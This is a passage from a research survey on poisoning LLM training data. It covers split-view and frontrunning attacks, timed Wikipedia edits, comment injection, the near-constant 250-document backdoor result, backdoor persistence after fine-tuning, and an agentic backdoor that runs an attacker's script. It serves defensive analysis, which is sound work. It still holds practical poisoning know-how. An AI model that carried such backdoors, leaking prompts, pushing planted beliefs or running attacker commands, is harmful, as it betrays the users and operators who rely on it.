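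The theorem applies to personalized federated learning, in which each user trains a local model on private data and a shared global model ties the local models together. Suppose one user wants to move the global model to a particular target. Under the theorem's conditions, which include convex losses (bowl-shaped, with no separate valleys) and a constant step size, that user can reach the target with a converging series of made-up gradients if and only if they can get as close to it as they like with a made-up dataset.

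The proof uses the attacker's local model to turn false gradients into data. If the false gradients converge, some fixed local model would exert the same pull on the global model. The attacker then builds a dataset that fits this local model by making up questions and recording the model's answers. The theorem assumes a learning method that recovers a user's preferred model from enough data, so honest training on the dataset produces nearly the chosen model and exerts nearly the chosen pull. According to the 2022 paper, this attack is harder to detect than false gradients because the attacker can hand over the whole dataset and prove that they performed the expected computations.

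In a volunteer run, by contrast, the outsider adds pages to a common corpus and doesn't control all of one participant's data. A language model's loss also isn't convex. And the theorem guarantees that a suitable dataset exists, which doesn't help someone who can place only a few hundred documents.

Bouaziz, El-Mhamdi and Usunier (2024), in *Inverting Gradient Attacks Makes Powerful Data Poisoning*, tested the idea on neural networks, whose losses aren't convex. At each training step, their attacker computes a harmful gradient, then searches for images whose correctly computed gradient is as close to it as possible. The learner adds those images to its batch and trains as usual. On CIFAR-10, the set of small photographs Gorbunov and colleagues also used, poisoning as little as 1% of the data could reduce a classifier to guessing. Poisoned images were still less effective overall than false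 gradients, because an image has only 3,072 values to adjust, far fewer than the number of weights in a network.

This attacker knows the model's weights at every step and makes new poison each time, whereas someone who edits a web page before the crawl has to choose the text months before the weights exist. Their goals also differ. A ruined model is easy to spot, while a backdoor is meant to leave the model working.

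A later result limits this equivalence. Boudou and colleagues compared poisoned data with Byzantine workers by uniform stability, which is the most that the model's loss on any example can change when one honest training example is replaced. A less stable method is more likely to do well on its training data and badly on new data. For convex losses, the stability penalty from f poisoned workers out of n grows like f/(n − f). With Byzantine workers and one leading robust rule, it grows at least like √(f/(n − 2f)) once a third or more of the workers are bad. Leaving out constant factors, 49 bad workers out of 100 give 0.96 in the first case and 4.9 in the second. Byzantine workers do more damage because they can watch the others, change their behaviour during training and send vectors that no dataset would produce. Boudou and colleagues have no comparable lower bound for smaller groups of bad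 workers.

Gradient checks therefore force an attacker who could otherwise have sent anything to work through data, which is a weaker position in both the theory and the experiments. None of these results implies that an attacker limited to data is harmless.

### Would validation loss reveal the poison?

Operators watch the loss on validation text, which they keep out of training. Whether poison raises that loss depends on what the poison is meant to do. An attack like the one on CIFAR-10 would raise it noticeably at once, and a large volume of false text might too, but a small backdoor probably wouldn't.

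If the validation text comes from the same corpus, it contains poison in about the same proportion. In the Covenant-72B example, if the model learned the poisoned text so well that its loss on that text fell from 10 to 0, the average loss would fall by 10 × 0.00000047, or about 0.000005. This would look like an improvement in the model, but one far too small to notice.

Clean validation text doesn't contain the trigger, so it doesn't test the backdoored behavior. A side effect of the poisoning might still raise the loss slightly, but an operator would have to distinguish that rise from the ordinary ups and downs of training. This is an inference from how backdoors work, not an experimental result. Gauntlet's scoring is no better at detecting the backdoor, because *Incentivizing Permissionless Distributed Learning of LLMs* describes its test samples as random subsets of the training dataset.

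### The peer who filters

Volunteers could also filter each shard themselves and leave out anything suspicious, but leaving data out would make them fail a check that uses exact recomputation.

Suppose a batch has four documents with gradients of 2, 4, 6 and 20. A peer suspects the last one is poisoned, drops it and sends the average of the other three, which is 4. The validator averages all four, gets 8 and reports a mismatch. Under the protocol of Gorbunov and colleagues, the group would then ban the peer, even though it was trying to protect the model. A peer that trained on the poisoned document without inspecting it would stay in the run.

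The rule is harsh, but relaxing it is hard because a peer that may drop whatever it calls suspicious can steer the model by omission. It could, for instance, leave out every document that criticises a certain company, and a hash comparison can't distinguish it from a peer that drops only documents it really suspects. Farhadkhani and colleagues (2022) raise a related worry that discarding outliers can amount to rejecting a minority's views when a question has no clear right answer.

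A gradient check with a numerical tolerance can miss small changes to a batch. Removing one sequence from a batch of 192 moves the average gradient by 1/191 of the distance between that sequence's gradient and the average. If the tolerance is larger than that shift, the check won't detect the omission. A malicious peer could then insert a sequence of its own within the same tolerance.

Gauntlet allows for peers that vary their data selection, so a peer that filters lightly should still score well as long as its update helps most on the assigned text. But the peer's filter protects only its own share of the data. If half the contributing peers had a perfect filter, about 125 of the 250 documents would still reach the model through the other half.

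A filter can cover the whole run and pass an exact check only if it is part of what everybody agrees on. The operator can delete the document from D, or write the filter into F so that peer and validator skip the same text. Recomputation would then confirm that peers had applied the filter. A careful peer's best option is therefore to report the document to the operator, preferably before the run reaches it, because deleting it later doesn't undo its effect on the weights.

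## How outsiders can contaminate a public corpus

The previous section assumed that some of the assigned documents are poisoned. This can only happen if the poison is online when a program copies the page. The program may be a download tool, a script that exports a whole site on a schedule, or a general web crawler, and each gives an outsider a different opportunity to insert poison.

| Case | When the outsider changes the content | Corpora within reach |
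|---|---|---|
| Split-view poisoning | After the curator has looked at a page and listed its address | Corpora that consist of web addresses, such as LAION-400M, a list of about 400 million captioned images |
| Frontrunning poisoning | Shortly before a scheduled snapshot, so that the snapshot captures the edit before anyone reverts it | Corpora built from Wikipedia's regular exports |
| Poisoning an ordinary crawl | At any time before the crawler visits | Corpora that redistribute stored web text, such as DCLM and FineWeb |

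Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, introduced split-view and frontrunning poisoning and estimated how much data each could affect. They assume an attacker who has little money and no special skill, can change what a small number of web addresses serve, and knows only what the curator has published. The attacker can't edit the captions of listed images or add or remove addresses. The paper also assumes that curators and the makers of download tools are honest. The attacks depend on the assumptions that people who download a listed corpus don't compare the files with hashes of the originals, and that a site's moderators need some time to notice a malicious edit.

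### Lists of addresses and stored text

Some curators publish only a list of web addresses and leave the downloading to others, because storing the content would cost too much or raise privacy or copyright problems. The LAION-5B list covers five billion images, which would take up several hundred terabytes. The list stays the same after publication, but the owner of a website can replace the image at any address on that site. Every new download is therefore open to split-view poisoning, even years later, though copies made before the change are safe from it.

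DCLM and FineWeb both come entirely from Common Crawl, according to *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026). Their curators publish the text itself, so the documents stay the same even if a source website later changes hands. Poisoned text also stays, even after it is removed from the website. If a spammer posts a comment on Monday, the crawler copies the page on Tuesday, and the site's owner deletes the comment on Wednesday, the comment remains in the snapshot and in any corpus whose filters let it through.

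Pluralis-8B trained on stored text of this kind. To poison that text through a website, an outsider had to act before Common Crawl took the last of the 96 snapshots behind FineWeb. That was by 2024, about two years before training began. An attacker who starts after a volunteer run is announced is too late if the corpus is already stored, unless they can gain access to the curator's account or the dataset host. They may still have time if the corpus is distributed as a list of web addresses.

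A poisoned document makes up a larger share of a corpus each time it survives a filter that shrinks the corpus. FineWeb is about 11.5 times the size of FineWeb-Edu, so a poisoned document that passed the education filter would make up a share of FineWeb-Edu about 11.5 times as large as its share of FineWeb.

### Buying expired domains

Domain names are leased, and when the owner stops paying, anyone can register the name and decide what its addresses serve. Carlini and colleagues measured how many images in ten listed datasets had become exposed this way. Three pair photographs of faces with names, and the other seven pair images with captions from web pages.

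| Dataset | Year of release | Images listed (millions) | Share on expired domains |
|---|---|---|---|
| PubFig | 2010 | 0.06 | 6.48% |
| FaceScrub | 2014 | 0.10 | 4.51% |
| VGG Face | 2015 | 2.6 | 3.70% |
| CC-3M | 2018 | 3.3 | 1.04% |
| Conceptual 12M | 2021 | 12 | 1.19% |
| LAION-400M | 2021 | 408 | 0.71% |
| COYO-700M | 2022 | 747 | 1.51% |
| LAION-1B-nolang | 2022 | 1,272 | 0.37% |
| LAION-2B-multi | 2022 | 2,266 | 0.55% |
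| LAION-2B-en | 2022 | 2,323 | 0.29% |

The researchers looked up every domain in May 2022 and again in August, each time from two data centres. They counted a domain as expired only if all four lookups reported that it didn't exist. They then checked which of these names a registrar was offering for sale, and left out names that resellers already held, since those are often expensive and slow to buy.

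For $1,000, an attacker could have controlled at least 0.01% of the images in the least exposed dataset and 0.61% in the most exposed. These figures come from the paper's revised table, while its text gives a range of 0.02% to 0.79%. For $60 a year, an attacker could have controlled 0.01% of LAION-400M or COYO-700M, which is about 41,000 or 75,000 images respectively.

Older datasets generally had more expired domains, but new ones can be vulnerable too. COYO-700M came out during the study, and on the day of its release 0.1% of its images were already on expired domains that could be bought for less than $1,000 in total. Its curators had spent nearly a year collecting the addresses, long enough for some of the earliest domains to lapse.

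An attacker can use an expired domain to poison a dataset only if people still download that dataset. To measure this, Carlini and colleagues bought six expired domains from each dataset and logged the requests they received for a year, starting in August 2022. Their server answered with an error message, so nobody's dataset changed. It received about 15 million requests a month, some of them from general crawlers and other visitors. To exclude these, the researchers counted a download only if one internet address requested at least 90% of the dataset's images on their domains, including at least one from each domain, and at least half of that address's requests were for that dataset. Although this rule misses downloads spread over several addresses, they counted more than 800 downloads in six months that an attacker could have poisoned.

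The group also tested whether an attacker could succeed by controlling only the images, not the captions. When they swapped 1,000 images in a local copy of LAION-400M, a model trained on it misclassified the chosen picture in 60% of cases.

### Had anyone already done it?

The opportunity had existed for years, so Carlini and colleagues searched for signs that someone had used it. They looked for domains that had changed owners since the dataset's release and now served different images.

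The original CC-3M images were available for comparison. Among the domains that hosted more than ten images, one fitted the pattern. A reseller had bought it and was answering every image request with an advertisement. A stricter comparison, which flags any change to a file, found two more domains, but these still belonged to their original owners, who had let the registration lapse temporarily and had re-encoded the images.

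LAION-400M was harder to search because the researchers had only numerical summaries of the original images. By April 2022, about 175 million of its 408 million images differed from their summaries by more than a small threshold. Most of these changes must have been harmless, and there were too many to investigate, so the researchers checked a few thousand domains, including the 700 with the most changed images. They found none that looked malicious.

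This is reasonable evidence that nobody had attacked CC-3M on a large scale by buying domains. The evidence is weaker for LAION-400M, since the group checked only a small part of its 5.6 million domains. The search also covered only domain purchases, so it would have missed images replaced by a site's existing owner or by someone who broke into the site.

The IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy accepted the paper for 2024, but its reviewers complained that the attack works only where standard integrity checks are missing and so reveals no new flaw. Carlini and colleagues replied that such checks were missing from every large dataset of the past decade. Three more had appeared without hashes after they first released their paper: MMC4-FF, Falcon RefinedWeb and OBELISC. The reviewers have a point about novelty, but the reply matters more to an operator choosing a corpus, because hashes protect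 a run only if the curator publishes them and the download tool checks them.

### Editing Wikipedia just before a snapshot

Wikipedia forbids crawlers from copying its live site. Instead, it publishes regular exports of all its articles, and many corpora include these exports. According to Carlini and colleagues, English Wikipedia supplied over 75% of the words used to train BERT, an early language model, and 1.5% of the Pile, a large text corpus.

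Anyone can edit an article, but other editors undo most vandalism quickly. About half of all reversions happen within five minutes of the edit. In 2022 there were two snapshots a month, so an edit made at a random time and reverted five minutes later had roughly a 1 in 4,300 chance of appearing in a snapshot. An attacker who knew when the snapshot would reach the page would have a much better chance.

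That time was predictable. The snapshot programs started on the 1st and 20th of each month and went through the articles in a fixed order, which took nearly a day. Wikimedia, the foundation behind Wikipedia, published the start time, and the pace hardly changed between snapshots, so Carlini and colleagues could use an earlier snapshot to estimate when the next one would reach a given article. They checked their estimates against copying times reconstructed from Wikipedia's public edit history. If a snapshot contains an edit made at 14:05 but lacks one made at 14:50, the program must have copied the article between those times. Neighbouring articles narrowed the interval further. Most predictions were within about 30 minutes of the reconstructed time, which was itself uncertain by about 27 minutes on average.

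The researchers also needed to know how long a malicious edit survives. Testing this directly would have meant vandalising Wikipedia, so they studied existing edits from January 2021 to June 2022. They identified reversions by words that editors commonly use in their comments, such as "rv", and assumed that each reversion undid the edit immediately before it. About 35% of reversions took more than 30 minutes, and 32% took more than an hour.

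A malicious edit can fail by arriving after the snapshot has copied the article, or by arriving so early that somebody reverts it first. The researchers combined the two risks like this:

share poisoned = average over all articles of (1 if the edit is in time, otherwise 0) × (probability that nobody reverts it before the snapshot)

For example, if the edits to two of four articles came too late and the edits to the other two had a 20% and a 10% chance of surviving, the share would be 0.3 / 4 = 7.5%. Because the exact snapshot times were unknown, Carlini and colleagues assumed the worst case for the attacker, treating an edit as late if it came after the earliest possible time and as exposed to reversion until the latest possible time. They then tried different head starts and kept the highest share, which was 6.5% for English Wikipedia.

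An attacker who made one edit to each of 1,000 articles could therefore expect about 65 of the edits to end up in the snapshot. Limits on the rate of editing and bans on IP addresses would have stopped an attacker long before they altered 6.5% of Wikipedia. The estimate also relies on choosing the best head start in hindsight, although an attacker could probably have found a good one from older snapshots.

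Other features of the method make the estimate too low. It allows only one attempt per article, and it takes survival times from edits that somebody reverted. A plausible false sentence that nobody recognises as vandalism could last much longer.

The researchers repeated the analysis for 35 other languages. In 22 of them, the attack would have worked better than in English. The median estimate was 8.2%, and estimates ranged from 0.95% to 25.3%. Smaller Wikipedias take less time to copy and change less between snapshots, so the timing is easier to predict. Language models for these languages also tend to rely more on Wikipedia.

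### Timing defenses and who adopted them

Carlini and colleagues proposed two defenses, both of which force the attacker to keep an edit in place for longer.

Wikimedia could copy the articles in random order, so that an attacker would know the day an article will be copied but not the minute. If the snapshot takes 24 hours and moderators need 2.5 hours on average to remove an edit, the edit is online for about a tenth of the period, and the researchers calculate that 89.5% of articles would be safe. This would take Wikimedia little extra work, but the protection weakens if attackers use new accounts to restore an edit each time it is reverted.

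The remaining 10.5% is higher than the 6.5% estimated for the attack without any defense because the two figures rest on different assumptions. The 6.5% is a deliberately low estimate, while the 10.5% is based on a 2.5-hour average raised by a minority of long-lived edits. Comparing them therefore doesn't show how much random order would help, but random order would certainly prevent the attacker from targeting a particular minute.

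Wikimedia could also hold each snapshot for a day and apply any reversions made in the meantime before releasing it. Extending the review time from five minutes to a day would raise the share of bad edits removed from 50% to 90%, leaving a fifth as many in the snapshot. The snapshot would be a day older on release, which hardly matters for training a model. A bigger problem is deciding whose reversions count. If the snapshot accepted everyone's changes, attackers could use the extra day to delete accurate text. Moderators also work at different speeds across articles and languages, so a delay that suits English Wikipedia may be too short elsewhere.

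Neither defense catches an edit that looks correct to reviewers, and neither helps much with Common Crawl. Nobody moderates the web as a whole, so nobody would correct a snapshot that Common Crawl held back for a day. Ordinary pages also have no trusted earlier version, and their owners may legitimately change them completely.

Carlini and colleagues told the maintainers of all ten datasets about their findings. Six, including LAION-400M and three others from LAION, now come with hashes of the images, and the most popular download tool can check downloaded images against them. LAION made the check optional because many users would rather keep harmlessly changed images than lose them.

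Wikimedia researchers acknowledged the frontrunning problem before the paper came out. Wikimedia has since replaced the system that the study analyzed, apparently for unrelated reasons. Wikimedia Phabricator's *Production-level file export (aka dump) of MW Content in XML*, an entry in the foundation's public task tracker, cites the ability to guarantee service levels. The new system exports text from a stored table of page contents, so the timing method from 2022 may no longer work. Wikimedia has also changed the schedule, now describing its snapshots as monthly, and directs users to the new exports. It is unclear whether the new system uses random order or a waiting period. There is no sign that Common Crawl has adopted a comparable defense.

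### Comments on ordinary web pages

An attacker can reach corpora that depend on particular web addresses by buying a domain, and corpora that depend on Wikipedia by making a well-timed edit. These sources supply little of the text behind a typical language model. Wikipedia accounts for only 0.067% of the documents in Dolma 3, a recent open corpus that comes mostly from Common Crawl. Graf and colleagues therefore examined whether an attacker could get text into the rest by using automated tools to post comments on other people's websites. This attacker doesn't know which pages the crawler will visit and has no access to the model or its training data, but can run the filters that curators have published.

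The researchers call their method HalfLife. It multiplies the probabilities that a page has a place for comments, that the comment is still there after a program extracts the page's text, and that the page passes the curator's filters.

Researchers scanned 181,857 pages from a late-2025 Common Crawl snapshot and found comment sections on 3.4% of them, or about 6,200 pages. They then replaced existing comments in their own copies of these pages with questions and answers averaging 37.5 words, and ran the text extraction program used for Dolma 3. The planted text survived in 71.9% of cases.

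The filters removed much more. Simple rules about things like length and repetition let through 28.8% of the pages. Of those, 40.4% passed the checks for English, and 47.1% of the remainder passed the quality filter, so about 5.5% survived all three. The probability for a page picked at random is therefore

0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013, or 0.13%

Pages with their original comments passed the filters 7.2% of the time, and Graf and colleagues found no significant difference between the two rates. These filters work on whole pages, so a short comment on a good page usually passes or fails along with the page.

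At an inclusion rate of 0.13%, an attacker would have to try about 190,000 pages to get 250 poisoned documents into the corpus. Most attempts would fail immediately because the page has no comment section. Pluralis-8B used about 38% of FineWeb-Edu, so in a run like that, about 650 poisoned documents would have to be in the corpus for 250 to reach the model. At the same inclusion rate, that would mean trying about 500,000 pages. The rate is probably lower, since a page would also have to pass the education filter.

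There are other reasons to think 0.13% is too high. A page that displays comments may no longer accept new ones, or it may block automated posting in ways that a saved copy doesn't show. Owners may delete spam before the crawler arrives. The sampled pages all came from a completed crawl, but an attacker has to guess which pages the next one will include. Graf and colleagues didn't post anything on real websites, for the same ethical reasons that Carlini and colleagues didn't edit Wikipedia. They tested posting only on local copies of WordPress, a common website program, with default settings that allow anonymous comments.

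They also point out that 0.13% of Common Crawl is more than Wikipedia's share of Dolma 3. The 0.13% figure is for an attacker who tries to comment on every page in the crawl. A more realistic attacker would reach far fewer documents, though possibly still enough for a backdoor.

Outsiders can also put text on somebody else's page through automated advertisements, but by the same analysis, this text does not reach Common Crawl. Common Crawl saves a page as the server first sends it, before the browser runs the scripts that load the advertisements.

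Curators could remove comments or filter them separately from the main text. They could also compare successive snapshots of a page and treat newly added comments with more suspicion, which would give Common Crawl data some of the protection that a waiting period would give Wikipedia. Website owners can help by requiring a login or limiting how fast anyone can post. WordPress runs 85.2% of the pages with comments, so changing its default settings could have a large effect.

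Volunteer runs may be more exposed to this kind of attack than runs by companies that keep their data private. Volunteers tend to use public corpora whose curators have published the sources and filters, so an attacker can test a text against the filters before posting it. Graf and colleagues note that nobody has measured how much this would help an attacker. Publication also lets outsiders inspect the corpus for poison.

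### Attempts on the live web

The studies above used purchased domains that served nothing, past edits and local copies to show what an attacker could do. In 2026, people began openly trying to poison training data on the live web, mostly to protest against AI companies.

*Engineers Deploy “Poison Fountain” That Scrambles Brains of AI Systems* (Landymore, 2026) describes Poison Fountain, a project that started in January and asks website owners to hide links in their pages. The links lead crawlers to faulty training data, mainly computer code with logic errors. On the project's website, its members say they want to "inflict damage on machine intelligence systems". An anonymous source told The Register that the members work for major American AI companies.

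These owners fully control their pages, so they don't face the obstacles a commenter does. Their text still has to pass the curators' filters, and a large supply of broken code from known links might be fairly easy to remove. Landymore reports that it is unclear how many owners will take part and whether AI companies can filter out the material. The project is also meant to make models worse in general, which is easier to notice than a backdoor.

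The Reddit group r/poison had 46,000 followers by August 2026, according to AdNews' *Poison groups are ‘lobotomising’ AI systems* (2026). Its members post false stories written to look like personal experience, which AI companies value as training data. DuckDuckGo's AI search summary once repeated a false claim that Donald Trump had died of rabies. This is weak evidence that the group has affected how any model was trained, because search summaries usually draw on pages looked up when someone asks a question. The claim could have appeared in the summary without being in a training corpus.

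Neither campaign has a documented effect on a trained model. An unannounced attack would be harder to find than either of them. Carlini and colleagues could search CC-3M for tampering because they had the original images to compare against. A page in FineWeb may already have been poisoned when the crawler first collected it, in which case there is no clean original for comparison.

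## How much poison is needed and how much screening removes

Researchers measure how much poison it takes to change a model by adding a known number of poisoned documents to a corpus, training a model on it and testing for the planted behaviour. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) did this at unusual scale in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* and found that 250 documents were enough to plant the behaviour in every model they trained from scratch.

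### The 250-document result

Souly and colleagues trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters on about 20 tokens per parameter, a common rule for making the best use of a fixed amount of computation. The smallest model trained on 12 billion tokens and the largest on 260 billion. The researchers also trained the two smaller sizes on half and twice as much text. They placed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random positions in each corpus and ran every combination three times, for a total of 72 models.

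Each poisoned document began with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by a trigger and then 400 to 900 random tokens. These documents were meant to create a denial-of-service backdoor, which makes the model produce gibberish when the trigger appears in its prompt. This backdoor is less harmful than most, but researchers can measure it during pretraining, before the model is trained to follow instructions.

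They measured it by perplexity, which is how surprising a text is to a language model. If the model gives the N tokens of a text the probabilities p₁ to p_N, then

perplexity = exp(−(1/N) × (ln p₁ + … + ln p_N))

For two tokens with probabilities of 1/2 and 1/8, the perplexity is 4. Ordinary prose has low perplexity, and random tokens have very high perplexity. Souly and colleagues added the trigger to 300 prompts and counted the attack as successful if the perplexity of the output rose by more than 50. With 250 documents it rose by more than 200 at every model size, but with 100 documents the attack failed. They didn't test any number in between, so the threshold for this attack could be well below 250.

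The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, which is 0.0035% of the smallest model's standard corpus and 0.00016% of the largest model's. The poison was about 22 times as dilute in the larger corpus but worked about as well. Souly and colleagues suggest that larger models learn from fewer examples, which would offset the dilution.

The researchers checked the result with a different behaviour on Pythia, an openly published family of models whose saved training states let anyone resume a run partway. The trigger was three invented Latin-sounding words, and the attack was meant to make the 6.9-billion-parameter model switch from English to German when they appeared. The researchers varied the poisoned share of the training data from 0.1% to 5%. The attack's success depended mainly on how many poisoned sequences the model had trained on, rather than on their share of the data.

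The one exception was that the model needed to see more poisoned sequences when they filled a large part of a batch. Souly and colleagues suspect that a model has to take a certain number of separate training steps on the poison, and a batch with many poisoned examples uses them all in one step. A few hundred documents scattered through a large corpus would hardly ever share a batch, so this would not hinder a realistic attacker. But all these models were trained in the conventional way, and none of the experiments tested peers that train alone for 30 steps and then average their weights.

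### A share of the corpus or a number of documents

Earlier work had measured the dose as a share of the corpus. In *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024) trained five models, from 604 million to 7 billion parameters, on 100 billion tokens from Dolma, the predecessor of Dolma 3. In most of their experiments, they poisoned 0.1% of the tokens, or 100 million. When they repeated the denial-of-service attack with smaller doses, it still clearly worked at 0.001%, or one million tokens.

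All five models were trained on the same amount of text, so raising the poisoned share tenfold also raised the number of poisoned documents tenfold, and the experiment could not show which mattered. Souly and colleagues could separate the effects of share and number because they varied the size of the corpus. The two results are fairly close in absolute terms, at one million and 420,000 tokens.

The difference becomes large when the corpus grows. The table assumes poisoned documents of 1,680 tokens, the average in Souly and colleagues' experiment.

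| Training text | Documents that make up 0.1% | Documents that make up 0.001% | Share taken up by 250 documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 billion tokens (the 600-million-parameter model) | 7,100 | 71 | 0.0035% |
| 260 billion (the 13-billion-parameter model) | 155,000 | 1,550 | 0.00016% |
| 500 billion (Pluralis-8B) | 298,000 | 2,980 | 0.000084% |
| 1.1 trillion (Covenant-72B) | 655,000 | 6,550 | 0.000038% |
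| 15 trillion (all of FineWeb) | 8.9 million | 89,300 | 0.0000028% |

Experiments on up to 260 billion tokens suggest that an attack's success depends on the number of poisoned documents rather than their share of the corpus. If so, a bigger corpus helps the attacker, who still needs only 250 documents and has more places to put them. It would protect the model only if the attacker had to poison a fixed share of it. The last three rows are extrapolations, and Covenant-72B has more than five times as many parameters as the largest model tested.

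Souly and colleagues found much the same pattern in fine-tuning, over a hundredfold range of dataset sizes. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a chat model from Meta, to comply with harmful requests when a trigger followed them. They then fitted a formula for the success rate, where n is the number of training examples and β the number of poisoned ones:

success rate = 0.86 × n^(−0.86^β)

Under the formula, reaching 80% success takes about 30 poisoned examples in a set of 1,000 and about 34 in a set of 100,000. If the required share had stayed at 3%, the larger set would need 3,000. The researchers warn that other formulas also fit their data, and an outsider who edits web pages usually can't reach fine-tuning data. Still, the experiment shows that the nearly constant count isn't limited to attacks that produce harmless gibberish.

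### What later training removes

A model that picks up a backdoor early in a run will train on a lot of clean text afterwards. To test the effect of that clean text, Souly and colleagues poisoned Pythia until the language switch worked almost every time, then continued training on clean data for at least 1,700 steps. The backdoor weakened slowly, at a rate that depended on how they had mixed in the poison. They compared only three ways of mixing it in and don't offer a rule for predicting the rate.

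In a related test, they trained on five fully poisoned batches near the end of Pythia's original training schedule. The backdoor's success rate then fell roughly with the logarithm of the number of clean steps that followed. Going from 10 clean steps to 100 therefore lowers it about as much as going from 100 to 1,000, so each additional step has less effect. The clean training also made the backdoor more precise. Right after poisoning, the model sometimes switched language at phrases that only resembled the trigger, but this soon became rare, which would make the backdoor harder to find by accident.

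Most people use models that have been trained further after pretraining. In supervised fine-tuning, the model trains on example conversations. In direct preference optimization (DPO), it learns from pairs of answers to favour the better one. Zhang, Rando and colleagues put their models through both stages with clean data and tested four behaviours at the 0.1% dose.

- Denial of service survived. With the trigger, some models produced gibberish in response to every prompt.
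- Prompt theft survived. The trigger made the model repeat the text it had received, which could include private instructions. In models with more than a billion parameters, this extracted more text than a hand-written attack did from clean models.
- Belief manipulation survived. The models favoured a chosen product or a false fact, such as California being larger than Texas. This needs no trigger, so it affects anybody who asks about the subject.
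- Jailbreaking, which means getting a model to answer requests it should refuse, did not measurably survive. The trigger often made the model's text fall apart, but it didn't make the answers less safe.

Zhang, Rando and colleagues suspect that their models were too weak to learn the jailbreak properly. Another reason may be that safety training directly opposes jailbreaking but includes nothing about the size of California. Souly and colleagues' results fit this second explanation. When they trained their poisoned Pythia model on 2,000 examples of German questions answered in English, the backdoor almost disappeared. On GPT-3.5-turbo, which they had poisoned during fine-tuning, about 100 such examples cut the backdoor's success rate to below 30%. These tests favoured the defender, because the examples opposed the planted behaviour, which a real defender wouldn't know. The explanation is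 also incomplete, because every coherent answer in fine-tuning works against gibberish, yet the gibberish backdoor survived.

Newer evidence on belief manipulation is less worrying, at least for models that undergo fine-tuning. Graf and colleagues, who estimated how many planted comments reach a corpus, also trained models of 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters on text that favoured, for example, Boeing over Airbus. At a dose of 0.1%, the 1.3-billion-parameter model chose the favoured company 19 percentage points more often than a clean model did. Supervised fine-tuning reduced the gap to 2.6 points. The smallest model kept about 40% of the effect after fine-tuning, and the two largest kept less than 15%. Larger models would lose the bias almost entirely if this trend continued, but Zhang, Rando and colleagues still found an effect in models of up to 7 billion parameters. The two groups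 used different questions and fine-tuning data, and neither paper resolves the disagreement.

A volunteer run that publishes its model right after pretraining would pass on the larger effect. Whether that effect fades would depend on what each downloader does with the model.

### A backdoor that runs commands

A backdoor in an agent, a model that can act on a computer, could do much more harm than gibberish or brand preferences. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, tried to plant a command that downloads and runs a script from the attacker's server. The attacker could rewrite that script at any time without changing the model again.

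One study trained models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens of FineWeb, with 0.1% poison. Each model then went through supervised fine-tuning, DPO and reinforcement learning on command-line tasks, all with clean data. One of the two triggers was a string of unusual punctuation marks, which an attacker would have to place somewhere the agent reads. The other was any file path containing the word "anthropic", which could turn up on a user's machine without the attacker's help.

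The wording of the poison made a big difference. Some documents imitated conversations in which the assistant responds to the trigger with the command. Others stated the rule in ordinary technical prose, such as a note about a software change. With the file-path trigger, the 4-billion-parameter model trained on the prose ran the command at least once in 32 attempts on 92.7% of prompts, compared with 3.2% when trained on the conversations. Hu and colleagues think that fine-tuning overwrites a habit of replying in a certain way more easily than a belief about what a situation requires. The prose is also harder for filters to spot.

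Larger models were more vulnerable. With the prose documents and the file-path trigger, the rate was 13.1% for the smallest model, 51.9% for the middle one and 92.7% for the largest. The punctuation trigger was much weaker, with a rate of 10.5% for the largest model. The poisoned models did as well as clean ones on standard tests and almost never ran the command without the trigger.

The dose results are a reason not to treat 250 documents as a universal figure. With the punctuation trigger, a 4-billion-parameter model ran the command on 20.0% of prompts at the 0.1% dose (about 500,000 short documents) and on 1.4% at the 0.0005% dose (2,500 documents). Those 2,500 documents contained roughly 500,000 tokens, slightly more than the 250 documents that reliably produced gibberish in Souly and colleagues' models. So with about the same amount of poison, a harmful action that had to survive fine-tuning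 was far less reliable than gibberish. Hu and colleagues tested each low dose only once, and the rate at 0.01% was lower than at 0.0005%, so these figures are noisy. They didn't test low doses with the more effective file-path trigger.

Even 1.4% might be useful to an attacker if many people use the agent.

### Quality filters

All of these researchers put their poison directly into the training data. A real attacker's documents would first have to get past the curator's filters. These include fixed rules and classifiers, which are small models that score each page for general quality, as in DCLM, or educational value, as in FineWeb-Edu.

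*Anti-AI in the Wild* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested such filters on text written to be wrong. The researchers collected 2,000 responses from Poison Fountain, the protest project that feeds faulty material to crawlers. Three people checked a sample of 322 and found that 68% contained at least one error, such as broken logic or an invented fact. The researchers then ran the material through their own reproductions of published filtering pipelines. The table shows the share of documents that passed each pipeline, including the one for C4, an older web corpus.

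| Text | FineWeb | C4 | DCLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poison Fountain | 13.0% | 50.8% | 0.1% |
| Unfiltered Common Crawl pages | 8.7% | 15.3% | 0.2% |
| Genuine technical documentation | 0.3% | 55.3% | 0.2% |
| Documents already in FineWeb | 84.8% | 79.6% | 1.2% |

In the first two rows, the poison passed the filters more often than real web pages did, partly because only 28.1% of the unfiltered pages were in English. If nearly all the surviving pages were English, about 31% of English pages passed FineWeb's filters and 54% passed C4's. The poison's pass rate was lower than that under FineWeb and about the same under C4.

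Most of the poison that FineWeb's filters removed broke one rule, which requires most words in a document to contain a letter. The filters didn't detect that the text was wrong. Poison Fountain's text resembles software manuals, which are full of numbers and symbols, and the rule removed genuine manuals even more often. An attacker who wrote in plain sentences would avoid the rule. DCLM let through almost no poison, but it also rejected nearly 99% of the documents that FineWeb's curators had already accepted.

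On their own, the classifiers scored the poison higher than ordinary web text. DCLM's put 42.6% of it above the threshold for keeping a page, compared with 11.2% of real English pages from the crawl. FineWeb-Edu's gave it an average score of 1.21, against 1.14 for ordinary FineWeb documents. That difference is small and doesn't guarantee that a poisoned page is kept, because FineWeb-Edu keeps only about 9% of FineWeb. But it casts doubt on the idea that an educational filter protects a run like Pluralis-8B, since a fluent false explanation looks educational.

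The results for code were worse. Poison Fountain's code passed the filters of StarCoder2, a code model, 93.6% of the time, almost as often as ordinary GitHub files (95.0%). About two-thirds of the code was faulty both before and after filtering.

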